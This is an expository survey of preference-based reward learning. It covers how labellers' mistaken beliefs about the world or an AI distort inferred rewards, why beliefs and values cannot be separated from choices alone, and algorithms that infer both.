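If the learner wrongly assumes that people don't look ahead, it treats things they want as a means to something else as if they wanted them for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, a helpful assistant would cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it would look for healthier ice cream.

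Marklund and colleagues consider a case where a person judges by bootstrapped return, the learner assumes they judge by partial return, and each comparison shows two single steps from the same situation. They prove that with unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward function equals the person's *value* function, up to a constant. Any false belief the person has about what comes next then becomes part of what the AI infers they want.

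Confusing reward with value, even slightly, can lead to very bad behaviour, including when the person's beliefs are correct. The paper's example has three states. In the first, nothing happens, and the agent has only a small chance of leaving at each step. The second gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can stay there or move on. The third gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the first. Suppose the chance of leaving the first state is 1% and the large reward is 100. An agent that always moves on averages about 0.97 per step. The second state has a high value because the large reward comes right after it. If the learned reward function is 97% true reward and 3% value, the highest-scoring policy is to stay in the second state forever, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

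The example depends on a reward that the agent can rarely collect and a stepping stone where it can stay indefinitely. Many tasks lack one or the other, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work.

### A robot in a corridor

The regret model accounts for the person looking ahead but assumes that she knows how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy show what happens when she doesn't, using the example of a robot that has to find treasure on a grid. One person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right.

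A corridor of five cells is enough to work through the argument. Reaching the treasure in cell 5, at the right-hand end, gives a reward of 10, and each step subtracts 1. There is a wall at the left end, but the labeller thinks stepping left from cell 1 leads straight to the treasure.

| The robot's position | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return she expects from there | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
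| True return with perfect play | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

She compares a step from cell 2 to cell 1 with a step from cell 2 to cell 3. Both steps have a reward of −1, so the partial return model predicts that she chooses each half the time. But she thinks cell 1 is one step from the treasure and cell 3 is two steps away, so 73% of the time she chooses the step to cell 1.

Suppose first that she judges actions by their advantage, as in the regret model, but calculates it with her own map. Stepping left in cell 1 has an advantage of −1 + 10 − 9 = 0, the highest possible, because she thinks it reaches the treasure. Stepping right from cell 1 has an advantage of −1 + 8 − 9 = −2. On the correct map, stepping left in cell 1 just pushes the robot against the wall. A learner that uses the regret model with the correct map, and models her as using that map too, can only infer that she likes having the robot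 there. The simplest reward function that fits her choices is her list of advantages, in which pushing against the wall is as good as stepping onto the treasure. A robot trained on this reward function goes to the left-hand wall and stays there if it starts in cell 1 or 2.

Now suppose that she judges by bootstrapped return, and the learner fits her rewards and her values separately. The learner can compare two clips that both end in cell 1. In one, the robot steps there from cell 2, and in the other, it is already there and pushes against the wall. Both clips score −1 + 9 = 8, so she chooses each half the time. She would choose the second more often if she liked pushing against the wall, so the learner infers that pushing has the same reward as an ordinary step.

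The learner fits her remaining preference, for cell 1 over cell 3, by giving cell 1 a value 1 higher than cell 3. Her false belief therefore affects the values but not the rewards. The learner then discards the values, plans with the rewards on the correct map, and sends the robot to the right.

In the first case she judges the action by the result she expected, and in the second by where the robot actually ended up. In both cases her belief stays fixed. A real person who watched the robot bump into the wall might well stop believing that the corridor wraps around, and Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to include such changes of belief.

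### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general under two axioms. They distinguish a person's preferences over complete futures, which never end, from her preferences over clips, which are all that anyone can show her.

The first axiom is that a reward function can express her preferences over complete futures, including futures that depend on chance. The second is that she has a fixed idea of how things continue after a clip, made up of a policy for the AI and rules for how the world responds. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after the first to the future she imagines after the other. Her idea of how things continue may be wrong about the AI, the world or both.

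The theorem shows that some pair of a reward function r and a value function V reproduces all her preferences over clips through the bootstrapped return, and that in *every* such pair, r correctly expresses her preferences over complete futures. So a learner that finds any such pair has found her goals, even if it never identifies her beliefs.

The proof measures each reward relative to r̄, the average reward per step that she expects in the long run. Her score for the future she imagines after a clip is then

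$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\bar r\big)+V(s_T).$$

Her beliefs affect only r̄ and V. Since r̄ is the same at every step, subtracting it doesn't change which complete future she prefers. To show that no other reward function fits, Marklund and Van Roy use only clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels. Her choices among clips of every length then determine r, apart from its scale and an added constant.

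That constant is harmless if the task goes on forever or always takes the same number of steps, but it can do harm if the length depends on what the AI does. Knox and colleagues describe a robot that gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches its goal. If a learner adds 2 to every step's reward, the robot gets +1 per step and maximizes its reward by never reaching the goal. So in a task that can end early, the learner also has to model what comes after the end.

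The second axiom also requires the labeller to believe that what happens in a clip doesn't affect how often each situation occurs in the long run. A labeller violates it if she thinks that a deleted archive is gone for good and that the loss will harm her every day from then on. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states to the model accommodates some choices that break the axiom, such as those based on partial return. But one would particularly want an agent to understand lasting damage, and the theorem as stated doesn't guarantee that it will.

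### Comparing clips that end in the same place

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knows that the walls are solid. The other thinks the grid wraps around, so she gives all the corners a high value. Both compared clips of random movement. To make the problem harder, the researchers removed all pairs in which both clips ended on the same square. The learner found the same reward function from both people's choices. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1.

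That many comparisons, for only 25 squares, would take one person between 12 and 21 hours at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues report. Their Atari experiments used 5,500 human comparisons per game, but they needed a reward function good enough to play well, not an accurate number for every situation. The simulated people in the 25-square experiment followed the bootstrapped formula exactly, so the experiment doesn't test whether real people follow it.

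Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. Her choices then depended mostly on where a clip ended and revealed less about her rewards. Showing her only clips that ended on the same square made learning faster, and this helped most when the values were large.

Comparing clips that leave the AI in the same position is probably the most useful practical idea in the paper, because it needs no model of what people believe. The person's expectations about what comes next apply equally to both clips and cancel out. For a coding agent, one could compare two sessions that finish with identical files, where one took longer or asked for more permissions. But such pairs reveal little about anything that differs only at the end, such as which of two finished programs is better. They also don't help when the person is wrong about what happened in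 the clip. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining their model with the work of Lang and colleagues on hidden events.

### What the labeller should believe about the AI

Dandekar and colleagues start from a different problem. In their cliff-road example, a labeller who trusts the car too much can be wrong about it in two ways. The car may fail to copy the clip exactly and go over the edge, or it may copy the clip and then drive badly. In a simpler version, a safe action earns no reward, while a risky one leads to a second choice between gaining and losing the same amount. The risky action is worth taking only if the agent will make the better second choice more than half the time.

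The right label therefore depends on how good the agent will be, and Dandekar and colleagues define what the labeller should ideally believe about that. For a fixed set of clip pairs, each possible way of labelling them would produce some trained policy. An ideal belief is one that leads the labeller to give the labels that produce the best of these policies. With unlimited, noise-free comparisons and an agent capable of perfect play, she should assume perfect play. If the agent is less capable, she may do better to take its limitations into account.

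Their theorem limits how much a wrong belief can cost. Suppose her estimate of the value of one action in one situation differs from the ideal belief by δ. If J is a policy's average return, then

$$J(\text{policy from her labels})\;\ge\;J(\text{best trainable policy})-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 can lower the agent's total discounted reward by up to 10, because in the worst case the agent repeats the mistake at every step. If she is wrong about several actions, the largest error replaces δ. A more precise version weights each error by how often the agent encounters the situation. The theorem assumes single-step clips, noise-free labels, and a policy that stores a separate choice for each situation and obeys every label.

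The last step of the proof is that two actions differ by at most δ in their true value under the trained policy. This step needs a further assumption, because δ is the distance between two beliefs, and the definition of an ideal belief only requires that it lead to the right labels.

Suppose a robot can take a safe path worth 1, or cross a bridge and then choose between a prize worth 10 and nothing (all values discounted to the start). Labellers prefer the prize to nothing, so a trained robot that crosses will always take it. One labeller thinks it would do so only 9% of the time, so she values the bridge at 0.9 and labels the safe path as better. Any estimate above 10% would have led to the right labels, so all such estimates count as ideal. Dandekar and colleagues measure δ from the closest ideal belief, which makes it about 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the theorem then allows a loss of about 1,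 but the robot loses 9 by taking the safe path.

The bound does hold if the ideal belief's values equal the trained policy's true values. In the example, δ would then be 10 − 0.9 = 9.1, which is more than the loss. Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal belief as accurate, but they say it is not derived from the trained policy. The theorem is best read with this condition added, because without it a labeller can be very close to an ideal belief and still cause a large loss.

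### The gridworld experiment

Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200 each. The agent made some share of its moves at random, which stood in for any lasting limit on its ability. A simulated labeller assumed some level of randomness, which could be wrong, and compared clips on that basis. The table gives the average return after training:

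| Randomness the labeller assumes | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Labellers with accurate beliefs, shown on the diagonal, get the highest number in three of the four columns, although at 30% their lead over labellers who assume no randomness is small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The exception is the 10% column, where a labeller who wrongly assumes a perfect agent gets 3.11 and one with the correct belief gets 1.47. The intervals there extend only about 0.15 either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

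A more accurate belief about the agent doesn't reliably help either. For a perfect agent, a labeller who assumes 50% randomness does better than one who assumes 30%. The labeller who assumes 10% does worse than the one who assumes none at every level of agent randomness tested, including 10%, where her assumption is correct. Her comparisons seem to be less useful for training, whatever the agent's ability.

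The table also doesn't fit the idea that overrating an agent is the more dangerous mistake, as it is on the cliff road. Assuming 50% randomness in a perfect agent leads to a loss of 4.45, while assuming perfection in an agent with 50% randomness leads to a loss of only 1.09. So the experiment supports the claim that beliefs about ability affect the result, sometimes by a lot, but gives weaker support to the claim that the most accurate belief is best. In a controlled experiment, Dandekar and colleagues also showed that changing people's beliefs about a self-driving car changes their preferences.

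### Accurate beliefs or recoverable goals

Dandekar and colleagues aim to give labellers accurate beliefs about the AI, for instance by telling them about its limits, while Marklund and Van Roy aim to recover people's goals whatever they believe about it. Which aim is better depends partly on what the developer does with the labels.

In Dandekar and colleagues' theorem, the trained policy takes whichever action the labeller ranks highest. Her doubts about the robot's second move therefore determine its first, and it never crosses the bridge. Their grid experiment likewise trained the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward function.

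A learner can instead treat her advantages as rewards and plan ahead. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studied this for people who assume the AI will act optimally. Marklund and Van Roy extend the result to people who imagine any other policy. They prove that if she is right about how the world works and wrong only about what the AI will do, her advantages still rank all policies correctly.

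The bridge example shows why. The labeller scores crossing the bridge at 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 relative to the safe path. Once the robot is across, taking the prize is 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 better than she expected. The two add up to 9, which is how much better the bridge is than the safe path. Her underestimate at the first step equals her surprise at the second, so a learner that adds up both steps gets the right answer. This requires the strength of her preferences as well as their direction. The learner has to infer that strength from how consistently she chooses, so the method relies on the logistic formula being about right.

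This makes mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability look less harmful than the cliff road example suggests, provided that training includes planning based on the AI's actual ability. The car would learn that its passengers want to arrive quickly and alive, and then choose the road that suits its driving.

The result does not extend to people who are wrong about how the world works and judge by advantage, like the labeller in the first version of the corridor. Marklund and Van Roy show that neither their own model nor the two older ones can be relied on to recover such a person's goals. How far their method protects against false beliefs depends on whether people judge a clip by where it ended or by what they think each action should have achieved. Knox and colleagues compared the regret model with a version of the bootstrapped model that used correct values, and the regret model learned rewards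 at least as well. But their participants had just learned how the game worked, so the comparison can't show how people judge when they are wrong about how the world works.

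## Theory: can beliefs and values be told apart?

Nora and Ines each pay an assistant to reconcile their monthly accounts, and neither will pay more than $5 a time. Nora thinks it gets the accounts right half the time, and correct accounts are worth $10 to her. Ines thinks it always gets them right, and correct accounts are worth $5 to her. Wrong accounts are worth nothing to either. If both multiply the chance of success by its value, they accept and refuse the same offers, because 0.5 × 10 = 1 × 5. A learner couldn't tell them apart from these choices, however many it observed.

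The difference matters once an AI acts on what it has learned. Suppose the assistant succeeds half the time and charges $4. Nora pays $4 for something worth $5 to her on average, while Ines pays $4 for something worth $2.50 to her and would refuse if she knew the success rate. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that no method can serve both people reliably if it sees only records like these. A method that recommends paying 70% of the time is right about Nora 70% of the time and right about Ines 30% of the time. At any percentage, the method is right about at least one of them no more than half the time, and more records of the same kind do not help.

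Lang and Forré avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows what the labeller perceived, and Marklund and Van Roy by using clips that end in the same place. In many records of people using AI, neither condition holds.

### Probabilities and tastes

Decision theorists have known about this problem for a long time. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's choices reveal both her probabilities and her tastes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate his result. If an act x leads to the outcome x(s) when the world is in state s, she values the act at

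$$\nu(x)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(x(s)),$$

where p(s) is how likely she thinks state s is and u is how much she likes each outcome. One of Savage's conditions is that how much she likes an outcome does not depend on the state in which she gets it. Without this condition, u depends on the state as well as the outcome o, and her choices no longer fix her probabilities. One can take any other probabilities q(s), as long as none is zero, and rescale the utilities to compensate:

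$$p(s)\,u(o,s)=q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(o,s)\right].$$

Every act keeps the same value, so the new beliefs and tastes predict the same choices as the old ones.

If Savage's condition holds, we can use bets to tell Nora from Ines. For a ticket that pays $1 if the assistant gets the accounts right, Nora would pay up to 50 cents and Ines up to a dollar. But a dollar may be worth more to someone when the assistant fails, for example because she then has to hire an accountant. In that case, the price she would pay for a ticket again depends on both her beliefs and her values. In 1983 the economist Edi Karni and his co-authors proposed also asking people what they would choose if they were told the probabilities.

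Benavoli and colleagues do not assume the condition. They learn ν directly without splitting it, which is enough to predict what a person will choose but not enough to help Ines, because the ν that fits her choices includes her false belief about the assistant.

### Any values can fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between her wishes and her actions, including her biases and false beliefs. The learner knows her policy π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

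For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and returns π. Suppose a user turns down every offer to book her flights. The table gives five explanations, where R_π is a reward function that pays 1 for doing what she in fact does and 0 for anything else:

| What she wants | How she acts on it | Planner and reward |
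|---|---|---|
| flights booked correctly, with little effort | She plans sensibly, but thinks the assistant makes mistakes. | (p, R) |
| nothing | She declines whatever her wishes are. | (p_π, 0) |
| to decline, for its own sake | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward. | (p_greedy, R_π) |
| to do anything except decline | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. | (−p_greedy, −R_π) |
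| flights booked wrongly, with much effort | She picks the plan that she thinks will serve her wishes worst. | (−p, −R) |

All five predict her behaviour perfectly. Because the data are consistent with every reward function, an AI cannot rule out doing great harm. For any policy it follows, there is some reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

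Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. The explanations in the middle three rows need only that description and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the shortest possible. The last row adds only two minus signs to the first, so simplicity cannot even distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

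These results hold for any programming language in which such small changes take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify every bias and its strength, and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because other degenerate pairs can split the complexity between the two.

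People's values may still be knowable. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. In practice, most learners are built with the logistic formula or something similar, which excludes the strange explanations from the start. If such a formula predicts choices badly, that is evidence against it, but data cannot be used to choose between formulas that predict equally well.

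### A belief model whose only feature is goodness

The same problem arises in the theory of Lang and Forré, where feedback is the sum of perceived features multiplied by their weights. Their trivial belief model has a single feature, "goodness", with a weight of 1. The amount of goodness in a trajectory is its true return, and the amount the labeller perceives is her feedback:

$$\lambda(\xi)=G(\xi),\qquad \varepsilon(o)=G_{\text{feedback}}(o),\qquad w=1.$$

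This model fits every possible combination of feedback and values. If a labeller rates a block of code at 3, the model sets her perceived goodness to 3. The actual goodness could be −7, 3 or 100, depending on G, which is what the learner wanted to find out. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner explains all behaviour by the planner and leaves the reward function empty. The goodness model likewise explains all feedback by what the labeller perceives, leaving nothing for the weights to explain.

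According to Lang and Forré, a useful belief model must be easier to know than the return function, and it must make the return function easy to work out from the feedback. A list of features such as syntax errors and security vulnerabilities might meet both conditions.

### What fixing the decision process achieves

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer people's preferences and their beliefs about a robot from the same ratings, which seems to be what Armstrong and Mindermann proved impossible. They reply that the impossibility arises only when the decision process is free to vary. If a process C turns a reward function R and beliefs M into ratings, then

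$$C(R,M)=\text{ratings}.$$

If C is unknown, we can pick any R and then choose a C that produces the observed ratings. Fixing C prevents this, because R and M must then produce the ratings together.

Their reply shows that the learner can still infer a good deal. If it knows that Nora multiplies chance by value and pays up to $5, correct accounts must be worth at least $5 to her, because no chance exceeds 1. It can also rule out that she wants nothing or is trying to do badly. But every value from $5 upwards still fits, each paired with a different chance. Gong and Zhang accept that "the non-identifiability issue is still there" and that learning beliefs as well as rewards makes it worse. Their method chooses among the remaining explanations by making an assumption about the form of the answer.

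Even when the decision process is fixed, the learner can still get the direction of a preference wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has a full house, which loses only if her opponent Bob holds the two missing tens. She stays in the hand. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that Bob's cards are weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that he has the tens. The two wishes are exact opposites in this hand, but staying in is rational for either one, given the belief about Bob's cards that goes with it.

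The learner also has to know C. In Marklund and Van Roy's corridor, the labeller's false map corrupted the inferred rewards only when she judged each step in certain ways.

If the learner knows both the decision process and the person's beliefs, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function is usually harmless. Behaviour then determines the reward function except for bonuses that the person gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. The economists Magnac and Thesmar published this result in 2002, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates it. The bonuses cancel out and do not change which policy is best, provided that the AI acts under the conditions the learner assumed.

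### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

A learner usually chooses between explanations by how well they predict behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks would be right 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal would be right every time if it were perfect, but small errors in how it represents her plan could bring its accuracy below 99%. Similarly, a developer who reads every line an AI agent writes because she thinks it will one day make a disastrous change would look like someone who enjoys reading code.

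Their procrastination example shows that a learner can make such a mistake with great confidence. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random errors is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes her whole record to random error and returns to roughly its original estimate. A learner that allows for people giving too much weight to immediate unpleasantness never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

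Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to a person's values, such as what she does on day 100. This can help when the explanations predict different observable choices, but the explanations for Nora and Ines predict the same ones.

The comparisons used in RLHF can have the same defect. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labellers who attend only partly to the merits of two answers and otherwise follow a default, such as a habit of picking the longer one. The log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j are then

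$$\ell_{ij}=\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j)+\eta_{ij},$$

where v is how much a labeller would value each answer on reflection, β is her attention and η is her default. If she picks the longer answer 73% of the time, ℓ is 1. With β = 1, she may value the longer answer more by 1 and have no default. She may also value the two equally and have a default of 1, or prefer the *shorter* answer by 1 and have a default of 2. The paper proves that suitable defaults can make any values fit any set of comparisons, so a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind cannot find the right ones.

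### How far a small error in the assumed beliefs can spread

No learner will have a perfect model of people's beliefs, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. Hong and colleagues are fairly optimistic. Besides their general bound on the error in the reward, they derive one for false beliefs about how actions lead to results. It limits the mismatch between assumed and real behaviour to

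$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, γ the discount factor and Δ_P the largest error in the assumed beliefs. For long tasks this guarantees almost nothing. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 800, far too large to be useful.

Their experiments went better than the bound requires. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, in which players tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play towards how these people really played, the error in the inferred reward fell. However, the learner had to find only one number, the position of the landing pad, which leaves much less room for rival explanations than an open-ended task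 does.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. If the learner is even slightly wrong about what a person thinks her actions will lead to, or about how much she discounts the future, the error can be 0.5 or more under all the standard models of behaviour. But with unlimited data, a mistake about how noisy her choices are does no harm in the standard noisy models.

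For example, a user has to decide whether an agent may deploy some code. She values success at 1,000 and failure at −8,900. She thinks the agent succeeds 90% of the time, so she expects 900 − 890 = 10 and approves. In fact it succeeds 89% of the time, so by her own values deployment is worth 890 − 979 = −89. A learner that assumes she knows the true success rate will conclude that she mildly favours deploying at 89%, when she should firmly oppose it.

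The error of 99 is only 1% of the 9,900 difference between success and failure, but it is large compared with the expected gain. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers the worst case, in which the person expects large gains and losses that almost cancel. Most everyday requests are probably not like that, but a decision to let an agent take a risky, irreversible step can be.

Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared distance between the reward functions' parameters. Two reward functions with tiny values can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. This is a fair objection to the bound as a safety guarantee, but it doesn't invalidate the experimental finding that better models of people led to better estimates of what they wanted.

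### What can separate beliefs from values

The records for Nora and Ines are identical only because they all come from the same kind of choice. Other evidence would distinguish them at once:

| What the learner observes | Nora | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| highest price she will pay the assistant | $5 | $5 |
| chance of success she reports when asked | 50% | 100% |
| highest price for accounts she knows to be correct | $10 | $5 |
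| highest price once she believes the assistant succeeds 90% of the time | $9 | $4.50 |

The most direct way to learn what people believe is to ask them. The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that researchers should ask people for their expectations as probabilities, because choices alone often fit many combinations of expectations and preferences. However, errors in the answers lead to errors in the inferred values. If Nora says 60% when she acts on 50%, the learner puts the value of correct accounts at $8.33. An error of a few percentage points matters more when the probability is small. If someone says 10% but acts on 5%, the learner infers half the true value. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) allows for such errors by assuming that the probabilities people report contain calculation errors and estimating their size.

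Offering people bets avoids relying on what they say. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) gives a procedure with two steps. The first infers a person's tastes from her choices between options whose outcomes don't depend on the state of the world. The second infers how likely she thinks uncertain events are from her choices between those options and bets on the events. The procedure depends on Savage's condition, and few people will want to place a series of bets before using a chatbot.

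A learner can also study choices where it knows that people's beliefs are right. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards could reveal what she wants. Lang and Forré mention showing people only behaviour that they can judge correctly. But values learned from easy cases have to carry over to hard ones. Economists often go further and assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities everywhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a strong assumption, and it is plainly wrong for people who are mistaken about an AI.

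When the learner already knows what people want, it can use the same method in reverse to infer what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game. With some further restrictions, the players' serve directions then revealed how they thought each direction affected their chances of winning. An AI could similarly use tasks with an agreed goal, such as passing a fixed set of tests, to infer what users think it can do.

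Researchers can change people's beliefs and observe how their choices respond. This works if the researchers know how much the beliefs changed and if the values stayed the same. Gong and Zhang's study shows that values can change too. They showed 12 people a humanoid robot and 12 others a wheeled one, expecting the robot's appearance to affect beliefs about its abilities. On a five-point scale, people in the humanoid group thought the robot was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella (3.58 against 2.92). They also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). A learner that attributed the whole difference between the groups' ratings to beliefs would have been wrong.

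Watching people in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity in the reward function when they follow a known decision process, according to a 2021 result cited in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Adding environments does not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, which fit behaviour in every environment.

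All these methods need some prior assumptions, and a learner can also rely on assumptions alone. This requires no extra data, but the learner's observations may never expose a mistaken assumption. A learner that assumes correct accounts are worth about $5 to everyone will be right about Ines and wrong about Nora, however long it watches them. Excluding extreme reward functions may avoid some of Skalse and Abate's worst cases, but only if it doesn't exclude the person's real values. Copying people's judgements of what is rational is not a simple solution either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgements vary between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

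Some decisions do not require the learner to separate beliefs from values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that certain predictions hold even when the data do not fully determine rewards and beliefs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though comparisons only partly determine the reward. To predict whether Nora or Ines will pay $4.50 next month, a learner needs only the product of the chance of success she expects and the value she places on success. The learner needs to know more when the explanations that still fit the data recommend different actions. Suppose that, for an extra $3, the assistant could check its work and raise its success rate on the accounts from half to 100%. The check would be worth $5 to Nora but only $2.50 to Ines, so the assistant should ask how often its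 customer thinks it succeeds before recommending the check.

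## Simulations and small user studies: algorithms that infer beliefs and preferences together

Telling Nora from Ines automatically requires a program that uses a person's choices or ratings to estimate both what she believes and what she wants. This is called joint inference, and researchers have published models that do it since at least 2011. All of these models set part of the problem in advance, and the easiest version sets the goal.

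### Known goals, unknown beliefs

Someone who keeps crashing a simulated spacecraft presumably doesn't want to crash. If the learner knows that she is trying to land between two flags, her mistakes reveal how she thinks the craft responds to the controls. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It assumes that a player chooses actions according to

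$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big),$$

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum in the first formula, a smoothed version of the best Q available in situation s. T contains her beliefs about the controls. It gives the probability, in her view, that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the true rules and searches for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues start from a known R and search for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable.

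To infer a person's beliefs about the controls, the algorithm needs recordings of that person on several tasks, where the goal changes but the beliefs do not. With only one landing site, it could explain any key press by assuming the player thought it led straight there. In simulations on a seven-by-seven grid, with users who had the buttons mixed up, the estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. In another simulation, a user steered as if inertia did not exist, and the algorithm recovered that belief.

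Twelve people then played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. A belief that the game runs more slowly than it does, with weaker forces, best explained their play. To help the players, a program used this estimate to work out where they expected each key press to take the craft, then issued the real command that came closest to taking it there. With this help, the players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

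This shows that the estimate was useful, but not that it describes a belief. A player who understands gravity but can't react in time would also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues similarly note that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. Whether the player has a mistaken belief hardly matters for a program that only helps her land, but it would matter for one that has to decide whether to explain the physics to her.

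### Known beliefs, unknown goals

Once a learner has estimated someone's beliefs on tasks with known rewards, it can use them to infer what she wants on a new task. In a grid simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that the standard method, which assumed the user understood the controls, failed to learn her reward function. The same method succeeded when they gave it their estimate of her beliefs. They also tried estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time, which did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. They report that without known rewards, finding the right beliefs is usually too difficult in practice.

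Mechergui and Sreedharan also take the beliefs as given. No single reward function works in cases like their mixed-up switches, so their algorithm looks for the outcomes the user *expected* when she wrote hers. Suppose a user relies on a wrong map of a building when she writes a reward function for a robot. She may want the robot to avoid any room that none of the best routes on her map pass through, and to visit any room that all of them pass through. The algorithm searches the real map for a route that respects all these possible wishes. If there isn't one, it asks her about the rooms that cause the conflict.

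In simulated grids of up to 144 squares, the algorithm needed 1.4 to 14 questions on average, depending on the problem, and its routes never violated the user's expectations. A simplified version of an older method, which treats the written reward as evidence of a single true reward, violated about one to six expectations per problem. But a program answered all the questions, always correctly. A real user with a wrong map may not understand why the robot is asking about a room she thinks it can't enter.

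### A detour on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues leave both the beliefs and the preferences open. Their learner sees the path that a diner takes through a few streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two donut shops. It considers many possible diners, who differ in how much they like each place, which places they think are open, how strongly they favour immediate pleasure, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how randomly they act. If θ stands for one such diner, then

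$$P(\theta\mid\text{path})\;\propto\;P(\text{path}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

For every combination on a coarse scale, the program calculates how likely a diner with that combination would be to take the observed path, and weights the combination accordingly. This exhaustive search is feasible only because the example is small.

In one case, the diner takes an unnecessarily long route to the vegetarian cafe. He may be avoiding a donut shop that would tempt him, or he may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The learner keeps both explanations and works out what each implies about his tastes. If he was sure the noodle shop was open, he must like it a lot. If he thought it was closed, his path gives no evidence of how much he likes it. A learner that assumes he is well informed can only reach the second conclusion.

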